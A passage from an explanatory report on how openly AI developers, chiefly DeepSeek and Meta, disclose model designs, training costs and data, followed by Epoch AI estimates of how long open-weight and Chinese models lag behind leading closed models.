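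The four motives don't explain every omission. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider for the 2024 index but gave no answer in 2025, although the partnership was common knowledge. Its November 2026 loss series included GPT-4 but omitted the model's size, which was by then of little use to a competitor. Once secrecy is a company's normal practice, employees need permission to release an old number but don't have to justify leaving it out.

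## What do DeepSeek and Meta disclose?

While OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the size of their best models secret, DeepSeek and Meta continued to publish theirs. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, releases the weights of its main models with long technical reports. Meta did much the same with its Llama models until 2025. Both companies have explained their training methods at least as fully as OpenAI did for GPT-3. But they have said less and less about their data, and Meta's newest models are closed.

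### How DeepSeek-V3 works

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a transformer with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. Much of the report explains how DeepSeek limited the cost of training and running the model.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large matrices after the attention step of each layer. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced these matrices with 257 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes all tokens. A component called a router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the eight highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs.

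As with GPT-3, a reader can check the model's reported size. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters:

58 layers × 257 experts × 44 million ≈ 656 billion

Attention, the vocabulary and the three ordinary layers make up the remaining 15 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, which total about 23 billion parameters. Adding the other 15 billion gives roughly the reported 37 billion.

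A router can send most of its input to a few experts and leave the others idle, along with the chips that hold them. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which affects whether the expert is selected but not how much weight its output gets. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones.

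To test this, DeepSeek trained two models of 229 billion parameters that differed only in the balancing method. The model with the bonus solved 74.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 70.7% for the model with the penalty. It scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice test MMLU, with 67.2% compared with 68.3%. Such comparisons help other developers because they give evidence about one design choice at a time.

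V3 also saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores information about every earlier token so that attention can reuse it. With ordinary attention, V3's 128 attention heads would each need two lists of 128 numbers, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct what each head needs, and adds 64 numbers for the token's position. The total is 576, about 57 times fewer. DeepSeek calls this method multi-head latent attention (MLA) and had already described it for its previous model, V2.

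DeepSeek's third large saving came from doing most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Most developers had trained large models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so software has to scale the numbers to fit the range those values cover. One unusually large number can then push all the others so close to zero that they become indistinguishable. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, in some cases only 128 at a time, so that an outlier would affect only its own group.

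The engineers also found that Nvidia's chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%. Their software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and they kept sensitive steps, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

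DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips, because of American export rules. The report explains how the engineers worked around the slower links by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data while the rest kept calculating. It also gives the learning rate and batch size for each phase of the training run. The learning rate, for example, rose to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and stayed there until the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, then fell to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion.

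### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and gave the running time for each stage:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

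The report does not state the training compute, but the usual formula gives it, with only the active parameters counted:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about ten times GPT-3's compute. Dividing V3's compute by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones, so DeepSeek reached about 35% of the 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit one. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs, so DeepSeek could plausibly have trained V3 in the stated time. The figures are consistent with one another, but all of them come from DeepSeek.

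The $5.6 million is the hypothetical cost of renting hardware for the final training run. DeepSeek explicitly left out the cost of earlier research and of experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the work of collecting data. In one such experiment, the comparison of balancing methods, the two larger test models each had 20.9 billion active parameters and were trained on 578 billion tokens. By the same formula, the pair took 1.45 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4% of V3's pretraining compute, which would have cost nearly a quarter of a million dollars at the same efficiency and price.

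The $10,000 figure for post-training is even less complete. DeepSeek generated V3's reasoning examples with an early version of R1, its reasoning model, and the figure excludes the cost of developing that model.

People have often compared the $5.6 million with much broader costs. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, calls V3 far more cost-efficient than GPT-4 and cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4. V3 was probably much cheaper, but a comparison needs to cover the same expenses for both models, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown for GPT-4.

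### The R1 recipe

OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, but had not explained the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and explained its training method in a paper called *DeepSeek-R1*.

The central experiment produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with the pretrained version of V3 and gave it problems in subjects such as math and programming, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Software checked each final answer against the known solution or ran the model's program against tests. The model received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

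DeepSeek turned these rewards into training with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had first published in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. The V3 report gives the full formula too. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* gets a score that compares its reward *r* with those of the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

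If the model writes four answers and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. It limits how much the model can change in one step and penalises it for differing too much from an earlier version of itself.

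Many earlier methods trained a second model, usually as large as the first, to predict how well the first would do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves much of the memory and computing.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. But they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several stages to produce R1:

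1. It trained the V3 base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the V3 base model again on all of these.
4. It finished with more reinforcement learning, this time also rewarding answers that were helpful and harmless.

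The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes two methods that did not work for DeepSeek: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through a tree of possible solutions, as game-playing programs do. Several labs were considering these ideas at the time, so the negative results could have saved them some expensive experiments.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, after review by eight outside experts. *Nature* described R1 as the first major large language model to go through peer review. The revised version added much of the detail needed to repeat the work. It reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, writing 16 answers to each problem. DeepSeek also described the problems used in training, gave the number in each subject, and added safety tests.

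The new version put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, training the final R1 took 41,000, and creating the training examples took 5,000. The $294,000 does not include the cost of training V3, which R1 needed as its starting point.

Peer review also led DeepSeek to address a suspicion about its data. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models for distillation. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included web pages with text written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. The reviewers could not inspect the data to check this account. DeepSeek has released neither R1's training problems nor its full training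 code. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face started the Open R1 project to rebuild both.

### What the V4 report adds and leaves out

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two mixture-of-experts models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. DeepSeek again gives enough information to calculate their pretraining compute:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
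| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3. Yet before post-training, it beat V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on most of DeepSeek's own tests. V4-Pro's estimated compute is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold Anthropic has proposed for laws on frontier AI. The formula leaves out attention and post-training, so the real total could be above the threshold.

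Both models can take in a million tokens at once. To save memory and computation, some layers merge the stored information about every four tokens into one entry and look up only the most relevant entries, while others merge 128 tokens at a time. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory that V3.2 would need for this stored information, and 27% of the arithmetic for each new token.

For post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then combined more than ten of them into one model. That model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. This is a form of distillation in which DeepSeek's own models are the teachers.

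DeepSeek also disclosed problems in training V4. The model's loss sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier saved version did not prevent further jumps. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while it was active, so the software switched it on only after a jump. The other remedy was to cap certain values at 10, and DeepSeek cites OpenAI's gpt-oss model card for the idea. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works, but another developer could try both immediately.

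The capped values are a small example of DeepSeek learning from an American lab's disclosure. V4 also uses Muon, a training algorithm that independent researchers published in 2024 and that Moonshot, another Chinese lab, adapted for large models.

The V4 report is less informative than its predecessor in other respects. Its account of pretraining does not give the type or number of chips, the chip-hours or the cost. DeepSeek tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this does not show which ones it used to train the model. American export controls make chips a sensitive subject for a Chinese lab, which may explain the omission.

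Liang explained DeepSeek's openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He argued that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's real protection was its team's growing experience. He also said that the company loses little by publishing and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. Cottier had guessed that American labs published for much the same reason before 2023.

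### Meta from LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. Meta's paper named seven data sources and their shares, which Islam and Zaman list: Common Crawl, 67%; C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, 15%; the code site GitHub, 4.5%; Wikipedia, 4.5%; books, 4.5%; scientific papers, 2.5%; and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 2%. This was a more precise account than OpenAI had given for GPT-3.

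Meta said it wanted to let researchers without large computing budgets study such models. To prevent misuse, it offered the weights only to people who applied to use them for non-commercial research. Within about a week, someone had put them on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them.

Llama 2 followed in July 2023, with up to 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. This time Meta allowed most companies to use the model commercially. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models let more developers innovate, and that the models become safer because more people can examine them. But Meta described the pretraining data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

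The first LLaMA paper named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, as a source of training data. Eleven days before Llama 2 came out, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint in *Kadrey v. Meta* drew on that disclosure. Meta has not said that it stopped naming sources to avoid helping claimants, but legal caution is a more likely explanation than a general wish for secrecy, because the Llama 2 paper explains Meta's post-training at length and even reports that Meta collected more than a million human judgements on which of two answers was better. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the model harmed the market for their books.

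Meta's most detailed report is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024), which came out in July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 models. The largest has 405 billion parameters and read 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta gave its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula agrees:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Llama 3 took more than 11 times as much compute to train as V3, partly because it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta said it chose this conventional design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Even so, DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Llama 3 on most tests.

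The report also shows how Meta settled on the model's size. Its researchers trained many small models with compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, found the best number of tokens for each budget *C*, and fitted a curve:

best number of tokens = 0.29 × C⁰·⁵³

Meta concluded from this curve that the best use of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is very close to what it built. OpenAI showed a similar curve in its GPT-4 report but withheld the constants. Meta published its constants, but only to two digits, which is not quite precise enough. Putting them into the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion, so a rival would still have needed its own experiments or the values in Meta's graphs.

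Meta also published a log of what failed. During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of these stops, and problems with the H100s alone caused almost 59%. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Meta also reported that the chips' speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of midday heat.

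Anyone planning a large cluster could use these figures to decide how often to save a model's state and how many spare machines to keep. Google had described similar problems in its first Gemini report, but did not publish a comparable breakdown of their causes.

Meta also restored some of the detail in its description of Llama 3's training data, though it did not resume naming its sources. It explained how it removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and said the mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

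Zuckerberg gave the commercial reasons for this openness in a public letter on the day of the release. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way its phone apps depended on Apple's rules. If many companies built on Llama, their improvements and tools would help Meta too. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not make money by selling access to models, so giving one away did not hurt its business. He also expected competition to be so intense that releasing any single model would not give away a large advantage.

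### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 with an announcement and a model card but no technical paper like the one on Llama 3. Meta still disclosed that both models use a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, and that it trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. The card lists 7.38 million H100 chip-hours for the two together. It describes the training data as a mix of public material, licensed material, and information from Meta's products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

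Meta no longer gave a full set of hyperparameters or a detailed account of what had failed. It mentioned MetaP, a new technique for setting learning rates, but did not explain it well enough for others to use. It also trained Maverick partly on the output of Behemoth, a much larger model that it announced but did not release. Other developers therefore lack the teacher model they would need to repeat that training, as they do with Google's Gemma 3.

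The release soon drew criticism over its test results. Meta had advertised a high ranking on a site where users compare chatbots, but the version of Maverick it entered differed from the one people could download. Some also accused the company of training on test questions, which an executive called "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Without a paper describing the training data and its overlap with the tests, outsiders had little evidence to judge the denial.

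In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had previously argued that openness made AI safer.

The group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that the model is closed and that Meta is not making its design or code public. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta planned to offer it to selected partners in a private preview. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as promising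 that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, when he said Meta was concentrating on strong models "at very low cost".

Zuckerberg had given safety as the reason in advance, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Open Magazine describes pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for some engineers and pressure on technology companies to show that their AI spending would pay off. Giving models away made sense for Meta as long as it did not intend to sell access to them. Once it offers a model to outside partners, free copies could compete with its own service. Llama had also lost much of its appeal, so Meta had less of a community to keep. These motives would explain closed weights, but Meta could still have described the design in a paper, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

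### Three models compared

The table sets GPT-4 beside the largest Llama 3.1 model and DeepSeek-V3, using the nine items in a full account of a model.

| Item | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "Transformer-style" | Yes: 126 layers, each 16,384 units wide | Yes: 61 layers, each 7,168 units wide, with 257 experts in most |
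| Parameter count | No | Yes: 405 billion | Yes: 671 billion, 37 billion active |
| Data sources and proportions | Only "publicly available" and licensed data | Four broad categories with shares, no list of sources | A few subjects and languages, no shares or sources |
| Token count | No | Yes: 15.6 trillion | Yes: 14.8 trillion |
| Hyperparameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Microsoft's cloud; no type or number of chips | Up to 16,384 H100 chips, 30.8 million chip-hours | 2,048 H800 chips, 2.8 million chip-hours |
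| Training compute | No | Yes: 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not directly; about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula |
| Code | No, apart from a testing framework | Code to run and adapt the model, not the full training system | Code to run the model, and later some parts of the training system |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-3, Meta and DeepSeek released their models' weights and gave the number of chips and chip-hours used. OpenAI gave a better account of its data, listing GPT-3's five sources and the share of each. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek has released its training data. A developer with enough chips could copy V3's architecture and settings, but would have to assemble 14.8 trillion tokens of its own, and the result would depend heavily on how well it chose them. The V3 report describes how DeepSeek selected its data in only a few sentences. DeepSeek says it used more mathematics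 and code than in V2, more languages and less duplication, but doesn't explain how it decided which pages were good.

### Why the scores are low

The audits of openness give both companies poor marks, largely because of data. Islam and Zaman, who applied the same 24 pretraining indicators to every model they examined, scored the two families as follows:

| Family | Models in order | Scores out of 24 |
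|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Llama | Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 | 10, 6, 8 |

DeepSeek's score fell steadily but only slightly, by three points over five releases. Llama 2 lost seven of the points that the first LLaMA had earned and gained three others. Llama 3.1 regained credit for explaining how Meta processed its data, and gained a point for hardware. Llama 4 does not appear in the audit, which normally required a technical report.

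These scores understate what a rival could learn. Fifteen of the 24 indicators concern data and none awards points for architecture or hyperparameters, so most of what makes the V3 report useful to engineers earned no points. The compute indicator is also strict, and Llama 3.1 got no point for reporting 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP because Meta had not explained how it measured the figure, although anyone can confirm it from the model's size and token count. But a score of 3 or 4 is about right for a reader who wants to know whose text went into a model.

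DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues call three of the most influential open developers, do even worse in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, averaging only 30 points out of 100. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, average 81. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI average about 41, calculated from the averages the index reports. The index also gives points for disclosures about risk testing and usage policies, on which the large closed companies publish more. Meta was scored in 2025, after it released Llama 4 with few details, so the score is weak evidence of how open the company was with Llama 3.

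### China's draft export controls

DeepSeek's future openness may depend partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

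The exemption should protect what DeepSeek has already published about V3, R1 and V4. It is less clear whether it would cover a new method, which is not yet public when a lab decides whether to describe it. The offer of simpler licensing suggests that some open-source releases would still need a licence. If the final rules treat publication as an export, DeepSeek might have to ask for permission before explaining a technique on the list. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

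## How long do rivals take to catch up?

Catch-up time is how long a rival takes to match a capability after it first appears in a leading model. Published estimates range from about seven weeks to almost two years. They differ so much partly because people use "catching up" for four separate events: another lab beats the leading model, someone replicates it, an open-weight model matches it, or the best Chinese model matches it.

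A rival lab had a better model than GPT-3 well over a year before anyone released an open replica. Cottier found that DeepMind had the better model, Gopher, about seven months after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021, so everyone else learned of it more than 18 months after GPT-3's release. The first open replica, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. A lab trying to beat a model can choose any size and design, but a replica has to resemble the original, so Meta gave OPT-175B the same number of parameters as GPT-3.

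Since GPT-4, replication in this strict sense has mostly stopped being a useful measure, because outsiders don't know the design they would have to copy. Researchers instead measure how long rivals take to match a model's test results. They track open-weight models separately because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. The lags for open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily, since nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, as Epoch AI points out.

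The table lists the main estimates, roughly by date.

| Model or period | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Another lab has a better model (Gopher, then unpublished) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Open replica (OPT-175B) | 23 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | A rival's model takes the lead | About a year |
| Up to late 2024 | An open-weight model matches the leader | About a year |
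| o1 (December 2024) | A rival's model takes the lead | Just over 3 months |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | An open-weight model matches the leader | 3.5 months on average |
| January 2023 to December 2025 | A Chinese model matches the leader | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Most of 2025 | An open-weight model matches the leader on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | An open-weight model matches the leader | 4 months on average |
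| February 2024 to July 2026 | Any newer model takes the lead | About 7 weeks (median) |
| June 2026 | An open-weight model matches the leader on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | An open-weight model matches the leader on a furniture-assembly test | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | An open-weight model matches the leader on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

### How the index works

Most of the general estimates since GPT-4 use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines many benchmarks because a single one is of little use over several years. Within one to three years the best models get nearly everything right, according to Epoch AI. The index links old tests to new ones by assuming that a model's result depends on its general capability and on the difficulty of the test:

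expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits these numbers to all the available results at once. Because some models have been scored on both old and new benchmarks, GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can appear on the same scale even if they have few benchmarks in common. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

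### How long a leader stays ahead

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The longest lead since then was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

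The seven-week figure makes rivals look faster than they were, because a model also loses first place when its own maker releases a better one. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, 16 models set a new record after GPT-4, and in six of those cases OpenAI beat its own record.

Companies therefore kept the lead longer than individual models did. OpenAI led from September 2024, when it released o1-preview and o1-mini, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, a little over six months later. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 after three weeks and kept it for seven months, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Rivals needed months rather than weeks to overtake OpenAI, but still less time than they had needed to beat GPT-4.

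A count of lead changes also gives small gains the same weight as large ones. Of the 16 record-setting models, 11 beat the previous record by less than two points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.2. The confidence intervals for these recent scores are more than ten points wide. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point, according to ProPakistani. By contrast, o1-mini beat the previous record by almost seven points, and the full version of o1 added another six.

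### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI first studied the question in late 2024 and estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The index did not exist yet, so the researchers compared models by their scores on individual benchmarks and by training compute.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used the index to estimate a much shorter average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It tracked the best score among all models and the best among open-weight models, then measured how long the open-weight models took to reach the same scores. An open-weight model counted as caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with 125 points to GPT-4's 126. The gap sometimes closed completely. In the summer of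 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading model, but the gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

Epoch AI repeated the study for 1 January to 28 May 2026 with a slightly different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.

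That rule is generous, since an open-weight model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap of eight points also suggests that four months is an underestimate. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

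Epoch AI described the lag as slightly larger than its October 2025 estimate of three months (rounded down from 3.5). But four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and the method had changed, so the increase is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

Epoch AI's newer measurements cover particular skills and show longer lags. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a version of the index for cyber tasks, it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test based on photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

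Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous version, which came out in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, whereas AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

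These two findings are compatible, because a lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. An open-weight model that in June matched a closed model from February was only four months behind, but it lacked the gains closed models had made in April.

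### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Over that period, the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better. It counted scores within one point as equal.

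The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. By mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was released that April, so the gap was about eight months, slightly above the average. According to the scores from May 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot passed o3 in late January 2026 with Kimi K2.5.

The seven-month Chinese lag is twice the open-weight lag for nearly the same period, even though many of the same models determined both figures. Part of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that closed the open-weight gap in 2024 but did not affect the Chinese one. Different rules for a tie probably explain much of the rest. The open-weight study counted two models as tied if their scores did not differ significantly, which can allow a gap of several points, while the study of Chinese models allowed only one point.

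### A worked example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60, the highest of any open-weight or Chinese model in Epoch AI's table that May. The first closed model to score at least as high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. OpenAI's best model before that date, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.21. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind Gemini 3 Pro.

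But Epoch AI gives a confidence interval of 148.44 to 159.28 for Kimi K2.6. Repeating the calculation at each end changes the answer completely:

| Assumed score for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model to score as high | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.44 (low end) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| 151.60 (best estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
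| 159.28 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | 23 April 2026 | None: Kimi K2.6 came out three days earlier |

Estimates of Kimi K2.6's standing range from more than eight months behind the leading model to being the best model in the world for three days.

The true uncertainty is smaller than this, because errors in the index tend to move all the recent models' scores in the same direction. The upper end of the interval is 7.7 points above the best estimate for Kimi K2.6, 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.6 for GPT-5. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 159, its competitors' true scores would probably be higher than estimated too. Epoch AI's resampling accounts for this by comparing the models within each recalculation of the index.

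A tiny difference in score can change the lag measured for a single model by months, because the record rises in steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. The first closed model to do as well was GPT-5, released 243 days earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.07 points more, a difference far too small to measure, it would have beaten GPT-5. The first closed model to match it would then have been GPT-5 Pro, and the lag would have been two months shorter, at 182 days. Averages over many days or models are more reliable, so Epoch AI reports those.

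### How long did it take to match o1?

The lag also depends on whether one starts from the leading model or from the model that is catching up. DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and the May 2026 scores support three different answers to how long it took to match o1:

- **About one month.** R1 scored 139.9. The first closed model to do as well was the full version of o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024, 34 days earlier.
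- **About four months.** OpenAI had released a weaker early version, o1-preview, in September 2024. It scored 136.0, and R1 was the first open-weight model to beat it.
- **About seven months.** The full version of o1 scored 142.8, three points more than R1. The first open-weight model to reach that score was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, in July 2025.

R1's confidence interval, 137.4 to 145.2, includes o1's score, so R1 may not have been weaker at all. But even with perfectly accurate scores, the one-month and seven-month answers would both be correct, because they answer different questions. One is how old R1's level of ability was, which is measured from R1, and the other is how long OpenAI's advantage lasted, which is measured from o1 until a rival fully matches it.

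Measuring from the leading model gives longer lags, because a rival that falls slightly short of it doesn't count as having caught up. The next table shows these lags for four OpenAI models that led the index.

| Closed model | Score | First open-weight model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B, thinking version (July 2025) | 7 months |
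| o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9 months |
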